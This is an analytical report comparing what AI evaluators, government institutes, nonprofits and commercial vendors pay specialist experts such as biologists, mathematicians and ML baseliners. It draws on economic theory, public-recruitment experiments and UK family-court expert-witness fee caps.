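None of these notices gives an hourly rate for an expert. A supplier on a £950,000 contract could hire a few senior scientists or many graduate students, and the notice would show the same total.

Britain limits spending on consultancy contracts mainly by requiring approval. Since November 2024, government departments have needed their top civil servant's approval for consultancy contracts worth more than £100,000 or lasting more than three months, and a minister's approval for those above £600,000 or nine months. These rules slow purchases but do not cap what the expert earns. AISI's notices use a procurement category that covers both research and consultancy, so it is hard to tell which of its contracts need approval.

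Government institutes can save some time by buying from a list of pre-approved suppliers. DSIT used one for a £348,959 project on AI risks to critical infrastructure (DSIT, 2026). Bids closed on 5 December 2025, DSIT chose the supplier two weeks later, and the contract started on 5 January.

Academics have two other routes. UK AISI's *Academic Engagement* describes projects that usually last four to six months and range from joint research to expert advice, with funding or computing power decided case by case. UK AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* offers £50,000–200,000 per project to experts around the world. The grants are slow, with the notice from UK AISI (2025) giving a closing date of 1 August 2025 and a start date of 1 April 2026. They suit a research group with its own idea better than an institute that needs a specialist, such as a virologist, within a month.

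### The European Union

The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office. Members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. The EU may therefore be unable to appoint a specialist who is working for a lab, even if she would accept the fee.

The Commission pays panel members, and the Act allows it to charge national governments that call on them. The Commission has long paid outside experts €450 for a full day of judging research proposals, or about €56 an hour over eight hours, which is a rough guide to what panel members might earn. If the panel's fee is similar, it will attract academics with a salary elsewhere more easily than people who earn their living from consulting.

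As in the United States, contracting with an organization avoids the daily fee. In 2025 the AI Office put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, with separate lots for subjects such as chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. That figure is the budget for organizations and doesn't show what the winners pay the specialists they bring in.

### What an institute can offer besides money

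In its posting, AISI promises pre-release access to several companies' models, plenty of computing power, direct contact with the prime minister's office and the chance to publish. A lab can give its own researchers deeper access, but mostly to its own models. Contractors for data vendors have little to show future clients because of confidentiality terms.

Both institutes also work with national security agencies. A biologist with a security clearance could learn which threats worry those agencies and test models for them. No vendor can arrange that for someone working from home. These attractions are strongest for staff and close collaborators. A chemist who writes 50 questions for a subcontractor may have little more contact with the government than she would have with the lab.

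An institute can also lose its influence. By November 2026 the American institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. ABC News reported that officials had asked it to report informally to the White House, which some people think could bring it more prominence and money. But a scientist who would accept $60 an hour because the public will see her results has less reason to do so while the institute is not publishing.

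## Nonprofit offers and a like-for-like comparison

Nonprofits can pay specialists whatever their funders will cover, because the $78.73 hourly limit on American agencies does not apply to them. Their offers range from about $30 an hour to well over $100. Many are prizes or payments for a finished task or a month's work, so they have to be converted to hourly rates before they can be compared with a vendor's.

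### People who attempt machine-learning tasks

METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an early 2025 posting for baseliners on software and machine-learning tasks, offered a base rate of $100 an hour, with more possible for very skilled people. It also offered two bonuses based on the average time baseliners took to finish a task. Anyone who completed the task got $50 for each hour of that average, and the fastest person got another $100 for each hour.

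Suppose a task takes four hours on average. Someone who completes it in four hours, but isn't the fastest, gets $400 in base pay and a $200 bonus, or $150 an hour. The fastest person, who needs three hours, gets $300 in base pay, the $200 bonus and another $400 for being fastest, which comes to $900, or $300 an hour. Someone who gives up after four hours still earns $100 an hour.

A typical baseliner would earn an amount in between. METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used 286 successful baselines from about 460 attempts, or 62%. If 62% of baseliners succeed and, as a guess, three people try each task, the bonuses add about $31 and $33 an hour, bringing average pay to roughly $164 an hour. The true success rate may be higher, because METR also dropped some attempts for reasons other than failure, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

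Mercor advertised nearly the same job in June 2026. Its posting, *ML Research Engineer*, listed pay of $75–90 an hour for baseliners on open-ended machine-learning research tasks. Another job board copied the posting under the title *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks* and listed the pay as $82.50, per task in one place and per hour in another. The hourly version is almost certainly right, since $82.50 is the midpoint of $75–90.

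METR's base rate is therefore 21% above Mercor's midpoint, and with bonuses its average might be about double that midpoint. Mercor required at least three years in machine learning, plus either a top-100 university or a job at a leading technology company, while METR accepted anyone who did well on a sample task and paid for the time it took. Mercor's applicants also start with a trial task. If the trial took eight unpaid hours and led to 40 paid ones, the effective rate would be about $69 an hour.

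Mercor's offer was better for someone who needed a steady income. Mercor asked for at least 20 hours a week, which came to $1,650 a week at the midpoint of its pay range, for as long as the project lasted. METR asked for at least 16 hours in total, or $1,600 before bonuses. The work also differed, because Mercor let baseliners use AI coding assistants and METR did not.

The comparison has two larger weaknesses. First, Mercor did not name its client, which could have been an independent evaluator, since METR also tests AI agents on AI research. In that case, the $82.50 offer did not come from a lab, and the evaluator was probably paying around $124 an hour, including Mercor's share. Second, METR's offer is more than a year older, and METR has since cut the pay in another of its studies. METR's *Task Development Engineer*, a contract role from August 2026 that includes baselining, lists no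 rate.

Mercor pays more for some other machine-learning work. Its *Artificial Intelligence Researcher* posting offered $100–120 an hour in February 2026 for designing sets of evaluations. *AI Research Scientist*, a Mercor job listed on jobs.ca in December 2025, offered $120 for a researcher with at least five years' experience. But Mercor's *ML Challenge Task Auditor*, posted in August 2026, offered only $70–90 for checking a frontier lab's tasks. Even without the bonuses, METR's $100 is in the middle of these offers.

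### METR's salaries

METR pays its own researchers well too. *(Senior) RE/RS*, its late-2025 posting for research engineers and scientists, listed a range of $257,795–450,885 a year. METR (2026) raised the range for technical staff to $285,548–503,116 and was open to paying exceptional researchers much more. The 2026 range works out to $137–242 an hour over 2,080 working hours, and its lower end is 1.7 times the $164,301 salary on which the American limit on expert pay is based.

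In *Careers*, METR describes its own base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, but this comparison leaves out equity, which can be a large part of a lab's offer. Still, METR pays its staff at least $137 an hour, so it has no obvious reason to refuse to pay a contractor $100 or $150. METR can probably also sponsor visas for foreign researchers, whom Mercor often has to turn away.

Other nonprofits pay much less for some work. Epoch AI's *Data Scientist (Contract)* listing, from June 2026, offers $30–40 an hour for collecting and analysing data on AI models, benchmarks and data centres. In July, OpenTrain, a platform for AI training work, offered $60–90 an hour for a researcher to work on AI benchmarks. Much of the gap could be because Epoch's job is entry-level and open to people in many countries, while OpenTrain's requires the right to work in the United States.

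### Biologists

SecureBio paid its baseliners less than vendors pay biologists. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with these baseliners on three molecular biology tasks, such as writing code for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. The baseliners needed a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work, and two years of Python. SecureBio paid them $200 for each finished task and allowed up to five hours per task.

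The baseliners spent 175 hours, and the team scored 34 attempts. Thirty-four five-hour attempts would take only 170 hours, so the total must include at least some of the time spent on two incomplete submissions that the team excluded. Pay averaged about $39 an hour, or $41 if SecureBio also paid for those two. A flat fee rewards people who finish early, but few can have done so, because attempts averaged nearly five hours.

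Mercor offered biology PhDs $60–70 an hour on its website in January 2026 and reported that it had recently hired 100 of them. The Information found that another company had paid at least 300 people $100 an hour for PhD-level biology answers, which took about two hours each. SecureBio's baseliners earned about 40% less than Mercor's biologists and 60% less than the people in that project. Even if each of the 300 people answered only one question, the project cost $60,000 in pay, compared with about $7,000 for SecureBio's whole baseline.

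Geography may account for part of the gap, because SecureBio used Upwork, a freelance marketplace with workers in many countries. The pay rates may also have been set well before the paper came out, since AI companies were already reporting results on these tasks in 2025. But age probably doesn't explain much, because Mercor was already offering $60–80 in its older listings for biologists with laboratory experience.

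Pay was also modest in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much language models help people with biology. Participants who could code and had a science or engineering background earned $50 an hour, and "non-coding experts" earned $28. These experts may not have been biologists, since the study was about novices, so the $28 is weak evidence of what a virologist would accept.

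### Mathematicians and prizes

Epoch AI's *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, from 2024, offered full-time writers with PhD-level mathematics $2,000 a month plus $300–1,000 per question, depending on difficulty. The work included reviewing other writers' questions. Epoch expected total pay to be about $10,000 a month, or $58 an hour for a 40-hour week. A September 2025 Mercor listing on jobRxiv offered expert tutors in mathematics and statistics $65–85 an hour.

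Writers took on a lot of risk, because their hourly pay could be far from the average. Epoch expected each writer to contribute 30 to 100 questions over four to six months. Someone who wrote 30 of the easiest questions in six months would make about $20 an hour, while someone who wrote 100 of the hardest in four months would make $156.

The questions went into FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with several levels. In 2025, Epoch AI offered $7,500 for each problem at the hardest level that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. A mathematician could spend 83 hours on a winning problem and still earn $90 an hour, but a problem that the model solved earned nothing. Thirty mathematicians spent a weekend in Berkeley working on problems and found ten that the model could not solve. If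 Epoch paid the full prize for all ten, the average was $2,500 per person, or $156 an hour for a 16-hour weekend. Epoch also expected each participant to prepare a problem beforehand, and twelve hours of preparation would lower the average to about $90 an hour. Epoch covered travel separately.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI funded the first four levels of FrontierMath. The $7,500 prize therefore shows what a nonprofit can pay with a lab's money, which is a poor guide to what it could pay in competition with that lab. Epoch owns its newer set of unsolved problems outright, and paying mathematicians is still the main cost of the set. Epoch sells access to the programs that check the answers, and by July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer. The value of its contracts for these problems depends mostly on how complicated the checking program is, and Epoch publishes no rate.

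Epoch AI has also paid people to take its test. Its *FrontierMath competition*, held in March 2025, guaranteed participants $150 for four and a half hours of problem-solving, or $33 an hour, and the top performers shared another $10,000. With 40 participants (an invented number), the prizes would raise average pay to $89 an hour, but anyone who didn't win a prize would still earn only $33 an hour.

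The largest nonprofit prize fund also had commercial money behind it. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, and the vendor Scale AI set out to collect questions in every field that the best models could not answer. CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The finished exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, according to Epoch AI, so the prizes averaged $200 a question and more than three-quarters of the questions won nothing. One contributor had 14 questions accepted and received $500 in total, from Scale AI, according to their page *Humanity's Last Exam*.

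CAIS also offered every successful contributor co-authorship of the resulting paper, listing people with more accepted questions higher. Vendors' confidentiality terms usually rule out such credit. But CAIS barred questions on virology and on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, so the exam's success in attracting academics is weak evidence of what specialists in those subjects would want.

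### The offers side by side

The table groups offers by type of work. Amounts are in US dollars unless noted otherwise, hourly figures in brackets are conversions, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Field and job | Commercial | Public | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning: attempting tasks | Mercor, June 2026: $75–90 an hour | OPM, 2026: at most $78.73 an hour | METR, early 2025: $100 an hour plus bonuses |
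| Machine learning: building or checking tests | Mercor, February 2026: $100–120 an hour; Mercor, August 2026: $70–90 an hour | UK AISI staff, September 2026: £65,000–145,000 a year (£39–86 an hour) | METR, August 2026: — |
| Biology: attempting tasks or writing answers | Mercor, January 2026: $60–70 an hour; The Information, reported 2026: $100 an hour | OPM, 2026: at most $78.73 an hour | Liu and colleagues, published June 2026: $200 a task (about $40 an hour) |
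| Mathematics: writing questions or tutoring models | jobRxiv, September 2025: $65–85 an hour | OPM, 2026: at most $78.73 an hour | Epoch AI, 2024: about $10,000 a month ($58 an hour) |
| Mathematics: sitting a test | — | OPM, 2026: at most $78.73 an hour | Epoch AI, March 2025: $150 for 4.5 hours ($33 an hour) plus prizes |
| Research on AI models and benchmarks | OpenTrain, July 2026: $60–90 an hour | — | Epoch AI, June 2026: $30–40 an hour |
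| Medicine | AITraining.jobs, December 2026: vendor medians of $37–180 an hour | OPM, 2026: at most $78.73 an hour | — |
| Law | AITraining.jobs, December 2026: vendor medians of $20–141 an hour | — | — |

Nonprofits paid roughly half the commercial rate in biology and in research on AI itself. The gap was smaller for mathematics questions, at a bit over 20%, and nonprofits paid more than commercial projects for people who attempt machine-learning tasks. But most cells in the table rest on one or two offers, so a single project with unusually high or low pay could change the comparison in any row.

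The missing figures matter most in medicine, where the best-paying vendors pay far more than the American limit and there is no nonprofit rate to compare with theirs. The table's biology category also has no rate from any buyer for people who have grown dangerous viruses, who are much harder to find than PhDs who can design DNA fragments on a computer.

### What 500 hours would cost

An evaluator that needs 500 specialist hours would spend $45,000 at $90 an hour, the median AITraining.jobs gives for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. At $300 an hour, Surge AI's median for its law, medicine and finance category, the same hours would cost $150,000. A $45,000 budget would cover 150 hours at that rate. Hiring through a vendor that keeps a third of the client price would raise the two totals to $67,500 and $225,000.

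Some evaluators could afford the $105,000 difference between $45,000 and $150,000 for one study. It is a little over a third of the lowest salary METR advertises for technical staff, and about 1% of the American institute's annual budget. SecureBio would have found it much harder to afford in a study whose baseliners cost about $7,000 in total.

Longer tasks could strain budgets even if hourly rates stayed the same. If each task takes 20 hours, 500 hours allow 25 attempts. At the 62% yield in METR's time-horizon paper, 15 or 16 of these would produce a usable baseline. Each usable baseline would cost about $2,900 at $90 an hour, or $9,700 at $300. The yield would probably be lower on tasks this long. METR's task developers have to keep making harder tasks as models improve, so each new baseline is likely to need more hours than the last.

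## Economic theory and other public buyers: who accepts the lower offer

An evaluator that pays less than a lab will lose some specialists. Whether the ones who remain are weaker depends on why they accepted. A specialist takes the evaluator's offer when

p + m ≥ r

where p is the evaluator's hourly pay, m is how much pay per hour she would give up to do work she cares about, and r is the most she could earn by selling the same hour elsewhere. A chemist who could earn $90 elsewhere, and would give up $20 an hour to work on something she thinks matters, accepts $75 and refuses $65.

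A lower offer attracts weaker people if r rises with skill and m doesn't rise along with it.

### Sorting by skill

The labour economist George Borjas applied this reasoning to American government jobs in 2002. Private pay had become much more unequal since the 1970s, while government pay had stayed compressed. Highly skilled workers therefore had more to gain from leaving government, and Borjas found that they had become more likely to work in the private sector. On this account, where skilled workers choose to work depends less on the average pay gap than on how steeply each employer's pay rises with skill.

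Suppose ten specialists rank from 1 (the weakest) to 10 (the best). Labs pay $30 an hour plus $12 per point of rank, so the weakest can earn $42 and the best $150. An American institute offers them all the legal maximum of $78.73, and none of them cares who the buyer is. Ranks 5 to 10 can earn at least $90 from the labs. If the labs have enough work to fill those specialists' time, the institute gets only ranks 1 to 4, and its experts' average rank is 2.5 instead of the 5.5 it would get from all ten.

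Now suppose the labs pay everyone $96, which is the same on average, and have room for six people but can't tell who is good. All ten prefer the labs, which in effect choose six at random. The expected average of the four who remain is still 5.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the labs can spot the best three and choose the other three at random, the expected average of the remaining four is 4.

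An evaluator that can recognise skill has more to lose. Without competition it could have hired ranks 7 to 10, with an average of 8.5, so even random hiring by the labs lowers that average by three points. If it needs only one person, random hiring does little harm, because the best of the four who remain has an expected rank of 8.8. If the labs have taken the best six, the best person left has a rank of 4.

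Labs' hiring probably falls between these cases. Mercor offered biology PhDs $60–70 an hour, a range too narrow to reward large differences in skill. But a vendor can invite its best contractors back and drop the weakest, and a very good biologist may qualify for better-paid projects.

Garibaldi, Gomes and Sopraseuth (2020), in *Public Employment Redux*, found that the US public sector hires a disproportionate number of educated workers. This holds within the same industry and in two-thirds of detailed occupations. In their model, government wages don't balance supply and demand, and some educated people end up in jobs that don't need their education. This is compatible with Borjas's finding, since an employer can attract many graduates and still lose the best of them.

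### Workers who accept less for a cause

Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model workers who care about what their employer does, such as doctors committed to saving lives. A worker chooses her effort, e, which is also the probability that her project succeeds. Her disutility from effort is e²/2. If the project succeeds, she gets a bonus, b, and satisfaction worth θ to her. Her best choice is e = b + θ, so satisfaction motivates her as much as an equal amount of money.

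The employer also pays a fixed wage, w, and has to match u, the value of her best alternative. At her chosen effort, her expected payoff is w + (b + θ)²/2. When the alternative is good enough to determine her pay, setting this payoff equal to u gives

b = √(2(u − w)) − θ

If u − w is 0.18, a worker who cares only about money needs a bonus of 0.6, while one who also gets satisfaction worth 0.2 from the employer's cause accepts 0.4. Both choose an effort of 0.6, so the employer with a cause gets the same work for a bonus a third smaller.

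Every worker in the model has the same ability, so it can't show whether the best people would accept lower pay. In the ten-specialist example, the best would have to value the institute's work at about $71 an hour to turn down $150. If all ten valued it at $30, ranks 5 and 6 would join the institute, and its average rank would rise only from 2.5 to 3.5. Motivation protects quality much better if the most skilled people are also the most motivated. This is only a guess, but that may be the case in AI evaluation, because someone who knows how dangerous a virus is may care more about the test.

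A virologist could also take the labs' $150 and donate part of it to an evaluator instead of working for it at lower pay. Besley and Ghatak argue that most people would find this a poor substitute, because they want to be involved themselves or can't be sure how the organisation will use the money. For the evaluator, the donation is also a poor substitute for the virologist's work if there are few other virologists to hire.

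Motivation can also favour the labs. A doctor may believe that improving a medical chatbot will help more patients than testing one. Besley and Ghatak warn that public bodies can lose their workers' motivation when new politicians change the mission, so an institute whose current work attracts specialists at lower pay can't count on that lasting.

### Spare hours

In the inequality above, r is the value of one particular hour. If labs will buy as many hours as a specialist wants to sell at $150, she gives up $150 for each hour she works for the evaluator. If the labs have only ten hours of work a week for her, the alternative to working an eleventh may be an hour of a free evening, which she might give up for $80.

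Mercor's published totals suggest that its average active contractor works only about five to ten hours a week. If labs hire the best six of the ten specialists for ten hours each, an evaluator that needs four people for five hours could hire those ranked 7 to 10. It would have to identify them and pay enough for those five evening hours, but it wouldn't have to match the labs' pay for every hour of their week.

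Sharing contractors also has drawbacks. Each new client means more paperwork, and a contractor who gets vendor work at 45 minutes' notice may be reluctant to commit a Saturday to an evaluator. Conflict-of-interest rules may forbid sharing outright, as the EU's may for members of its scientific panel. An expert who writes for both a lab and an evaluator could also reuse the same ideas in the lab's training data and the evaluator's test, which would make the test easier for that lab's model. An evaluator can reduce this risk by using shared experts as baseliners or graders and having someone else write the questions.

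### Experiments on public recruitment

Field experiments can show whether better offers change who applies. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a recruitment drive for public jobs in Mexico that announced different salaries at randomly chosen sites. Applicants took exams in intellectual ability, personality and motivation, and a random selection of them then received job offers. The sample was 1,920 people from 113 schools in 106 localities, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*.

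Dal Bó and colleagues found that higher salaries attracted Mexican job seekers with higher IQ scores, and found no sign that these people were less motivated. More people also accepted the job when it paid more. They estimate a labour supply elasticity of about 2, meaning that a 1% rise in pay increases the supply of workers by about 2%. An employer facing such workers can pay less than its rivals without losing everyone. If the same elasticity held for biologists, a buyer that paid 40% less, as SecureBio did compared with Mercor, would get about 36% as many acceptances (0.6² = 0.36). Biologists choosing freelance work may respond quite differently from the job seekers in Mexico.

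*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia, where the government was recruiting nationwide for a new community health position. The experiment varied the advertised career prospects but not the pay. Advertisements stressed career opportunities in some districts and benefits to the community in the control districts, according to *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, an earlier paper on the same experiment. Benevit, in *How do career benefits affect the recruitment and productivity of civil service agents?*, gives the sample as 1,585 adults.

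The career advertisements did attract applicants who were less motivated to help others on average, but only among the less talented. The extra applicants at the top were more talented and equally motivated to help others, and the government hired them. Ashraf and colleagues found that they provided more services than those recruited with the community message, and that child malnutrition was 25% lower where they worked. The average applicant therefore matters less than the people an employer hires, provided the employer can identify the better applicants.

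Higher pay was less successful in Uganda. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied the monthly earnings advertised for community health promoters working with BRAC, a large development organisation. The recruitment experiment covered 4,863 potential applicants, and another 6,845 women took part in an experiment on how earnings affect perceptions of the job. Higher advertised earnings attracted 36% more applicants and made vacancies easier to fill. But people took the higher earnings as a sign that the job did less for the community, and strongly prosocial candidates, who tended to stay longer and perform better, were less likely to apply.

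A later experiment with agricultural extension workers in Sierra Leone is another reason for caution. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues found that financial incentives and community monitoring improved services, but reported "no good news" on recruitment.

The results from Mexico and Zambia suggest that an evaluator could improve its applicant pool by making a better offer, but the result from Uganda suggests that doing so could put off some of the people who care most. The Ugandan effect seems less likely in AI evaluation. A biologist who hears that a nonprofit pays $70 instead of $40 has little reason to conclude that its safety tests are less useful, especially since she has probably seen vendors advertise the same rate.

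All of these jobs also differ from occasional expert work. The experiments changed one employer's offer while the alternatives stayed the same, whereas AI labs have raised the value of the alternative to working for an evaluator. When an evaluator cuts pay, it can change who takes part as well as how many, as METR's experience with lower pay in one of its studies suggests.

### Expert witnesses at capped rates

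The family courts of England and Wales are closer to the evaluators' position. They often need a radiologist or paediatrician to explain injuries, for example when deciding whether a baby's fractured skull was an accident and whether the child can safely go home. The Legal Aid Agency helps pay for that evidence when a parent qualifies for legal aid, and it caps the hourly rate.

The government introduced these caps in October 2011 and cut most of them by 20% in December 2013. The table gives a selection from the Legal Aid Agency's *Guidance on the Remuneration of Expert Witnesses in Family Cases* (2026).

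| Expert | October 2011 | April 2013 | Since December 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist, outside London | £135 | £135 | £108 |
| Psychiatrist, London | £90 | £135 | £108 |
| Child psychologist, outside London | £126 | £126 | £100.80 |
| Child psychologist, London | £90 | £126 | £100.80 |
| Paediatrician, outside London | £135 | £135 | £108 |
| Paediatrician, London | £90 | £90 | £72 |
| Radiologist | £135 | £135 | £108 |
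| Neuroradiologist | £171 | £171 | £136.80 |

London psychiatrists and child psychologists still earn more in cash than under the 2011 caps, because the government had raised their rates a few months before the cut. But inflation has reduced the real value of all these rates since 2013. At an illustrative 3% a year, £108 in mid-2026 would buy what about £75 bought in 2013.

The effective rate can be lower still. The agency usually wants advance approval if a psychiatrist needs more than 15 hours to assess one person and write a report. If she works 20 hours and the agency pays for 15, she earns £81 an hour instead of £108. The agency also pays no cancellation fee when an expert gets at least 72 hours' notice, so a doctor who clears a day for a hearing may earn nothing for it.

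In 2018 the head of the family courts, Sir Andrew McFarlane, set up the Working Group on Medical Experts in the Family Courts to investigate a reported shortage. Its *Final Report* (2020) draws on surveys of 412 health professionals and 297 lawyers and judges. Of the lawyers and judges, 92.5% had experienced a shortage of medical experts, 84% thought experts were unable or unwilling to work at legal aid rates, and 54% had noticed a decline in the quality of reports.

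These figures measure what people had experienced and believed. The surveys went out through professional bodies and social media, nobody knows the response rate, and people who had struggled to find an expert had more reason to reply. The working group didn't count active experts before and after the 2013 cut or compare the reports of more and less experienced experts, so it couldn't measure how much the cut reduced supply or experience.

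The answers are still useful because they separate shortage from quality:

| Speciality | Legal respondents reporting a shortage | Legal respondents reporting worse reports |
|---|---|---|
| Child psychologists | 65% | 34% |
| Paediatricians | 67% | 26% |
| Child psychiatrists | 67% | 22% |
| Radiologists | 48% | 7% |
| Neuroradiologists | 43% | 4% |

Complaints about quality were about half as common as complaints about shortage for child psychologists, but only a tenth as common for neuroradiologists. A court probably can't replace a neuroradiologist with someone less specialised, so it waits. The working group concluded that the main effect of the shortages was delay. One respondent reported contacting ten radiologists about a baby injured in January and finding only one who would work at legal aid rates, who couldn't report until August.

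Some respondents also said that good experts were retiring and few younger ones were replacing them. If so, a buyer that pays little may have an older, more experienced group for some years before quality suffers.

Official rates let paediatricians charge only £72 an hour in London, two-thirds of the rate elsewhere, yet respondents reported a shortage of them less often there than in the South or North. The 37 respondents who reported a shortage in London equalled about 51% of the 72 who mainly practised there. The same calculation gives 56% in the South and 77% in the North. These figures are weak evidence against a simple pay explanation, which would predict the worst shortage in London. Some respondents worked in several regions, London has many hospitals, and a London lawyer can hire a paediatrician from elsewhere at the higher rate.

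Some experts also got more than the cap. When they refused the official rate, courts often had the local authority pay the difference, and one respondent mentioned a shortfall of £5,000. The shortage would probably have been worse if everyone had stuck to the cap.

Pay was the health professionals' most common complaint, but they also named many other obstacles. About 58% worried about criticism from judges, lawyers or the press, and 38% cited inflexible court timetables. The lawyers put more weight on pay than the health professionals did. Only half of the health professionals gave the work one of the two lowest scores for financial attractiveness, and about a third chose the middle score.

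The strongest evidence of scarcity comes from the buyer, the Legal Aid Agency, which introduced higher guideline rates for certain experts in 2020 and justifies them in its guidance by an "identified scarcity". A paediatric neuroradiologist can now charge £180 instead of £136.80, and a London paediatrician £108 instead of £72, without special approval. Other experts can exceed the cap if their evidence is key to the case and either the material needs someone very senior or very few people can provide the evidence. The agency thus accepts that its standard rates don't always buy enough scarce or senior people, but this doesn't show that experts who accept those rates do worse work.

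The government has raised other legal aid fees since then. In September 2022 it raised rates for experts in criminal cases, but not for those in family cases. After a review of civil legal aid that began in 2023, the Ministry of Justice's *Civil legal aid* consultation proposed increases for housing and immigration work, where the ministry saw the most acute problems. The government confirmed increases for both areas in a statement (UK Parliament, 2025). Asked about family experts that November, the justice minister Sarah Sackman said their pay remained under review (*Family Proceedings*, Sackman, 2025). The Legal Aid Agency has said that local authorities should not normally make up shortfalls in experts' fees. If courts follow this, the cap will limit experts' pay more strictly unless the agency approves more exceptions.

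### How far the court experience applies to AI evaluation

AI evaluators, like courts, depend on very small specialities. A few refusals can leave a court without a paediatric neuroradiologist, and the same could happen to an evaluator looking for someone who has grown a particular virus. Higher pay can draw specialists back into such work, but it can't quickly produce new ones.

Many of these experts also have a main job and can take on outside work only if their employer allows it. In the working group's surveys, 35% of health professionals named a lack of support from their National Health Service employer as an obstacle, while only 3% of the legal respondents blamed employers for not making room for the work. An evaluator could likewise overlook the employer's role and blame Mercor's rates for losing a biologist whose university had refused permission.

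Evaluators don't have to put their experts through public cross-examination. They can offer anonymity, fixed dates and prompt payment, which would remove several of the doctors' complaints without raising the hourly rate.

But evaluators may be less able to wait than courts. When doctors are scarce, a court can postpone a decision until the right one is free, although the delay may harm the child. An evaluator that gets access to a model shortly before its release may have to use weaker experts or run a smaller test.

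Courts also have better protection against weak experts than evaluators do. In cases about children, the Legal Aid Agency pays only for experts who meet the family courts' standards. Lawyers can also challenge an expert's conclusions in front of a judge. An evaluator sets its own minimum standard, and outsiders can't challenge an answer key that it keeps private.

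## Case evidence: who takes part in independent AI evaluations

Few evaluators publish much about the people they pay. METR publishes more than most, and it cut pay by two-thirds between two of its studies, so it is the best case for studying the effects of lower pay.

### METR's pay cut

Both studies measured whether AI tools speed up experienced open-source developers. Developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed AI for some tasks and banned it for the others, and the developers recorded how long each one took. METR paid them $150 an hour in the first study, which used data from February to June 2025, and $50 an hour in the second, which began in August 2025.

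In the first study, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the second, METR estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for ten developers returning from the first study and by 4% for 47 new recruits. The confidence intervals for both estimates extend to a 9% slowdown, so neither rules out that AI made no difference.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. Many developers had started using AI agents during 2025, and a growing share refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their work without them. Of those who joined, 30–50% told METR that they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which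 METR had banned AI. The study therefore missed the people and tasks most likely to show a large benefit, and METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up.

METR believes the lower pay probably added to these selection effects, but it concluded from its interviews and surveys that developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause. This ranking is plausible but hard to check, because pay, the AI tools and the mix of developers all changed between the studies, and nobody in the second study was paid the old rate. Developers may also be more willing to tell a researcher about their enthusiasm for AI than about wanting more money.

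Even perfect interviews might not separate the two causes, because each makes the other worse. Suppose a developer has two similar tasks, each of which takes one hour with AI and k hours without it. If METR bans AI for one of them, it pays her for 1 + k hours, and she loses k − 1 hours compared with using AI for both. At an hourly rate of p, she earns

p × (k + 1) ÷ (k − 1)

for each hour she loses.

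| Speed-up she expects from AI | Pay per lost hour at $50 | Pay per lost hour at $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | $150 | $450 |
| Ten times as fast | $61 | $183 |

If a developer values her time at $100 an hour, she refuses only when the pay is $50 and she expects AI to make her ten times as fast. Either the old rate or weaker AI would have kept her in the study, so her refusal can't be split into a part due to pay and a part due to AI. Her decision depends on the speed-up she expects, which may be far from the real one, since METR's first study found that developers' own estimates were unreliable.

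Despite the lower rate, the 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience. Some of the most skilled people may still have stayed away, but the distortion METR describes comes from people's attitude to AI rather than their ability, so checking participants' credentials may not reveal it.

The study is also an unusual test of pay because the developers were working on their own projects, so METR's $50 came on top of whatever they already got from the work. A chemist who writes test questions for an evaluator isn't advancing their own project, and might react more strongly to a pay cut of the same size.

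Becker and colleagues suggest several ways to fix the study's design, including shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part because they could have to work without AI for the whole study.

In November 2026 METR piloted a study design that lets all participants use AI. This removes what METR considers the main reason people refuse to take part, whatever the pay. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes how participants spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.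 The design measures how much more one model helps than another, but not how much either helps compared with no AI.

### The people behind the time horizon

METR's time horizons depend on a different group, its baseliners. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Those who attempted software engineering tasks had more experience than the others.

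Five years of experience may be what METR wanted, rather than the most it could get. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, says METR looks for people with reasonable expertise who would naturally do its tasks in the real world. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these people to a new hire or a freelancer, who knows the field but not the particular project.

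Familiarity with a codebase can make a large difference. METR gave its contract baseliners a few real problems from its own software and compared them with the staff who maintained it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on the four problems with times for both groups. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Maintainers also graded solutions more consistently, with correlations between graders of 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for contractors.

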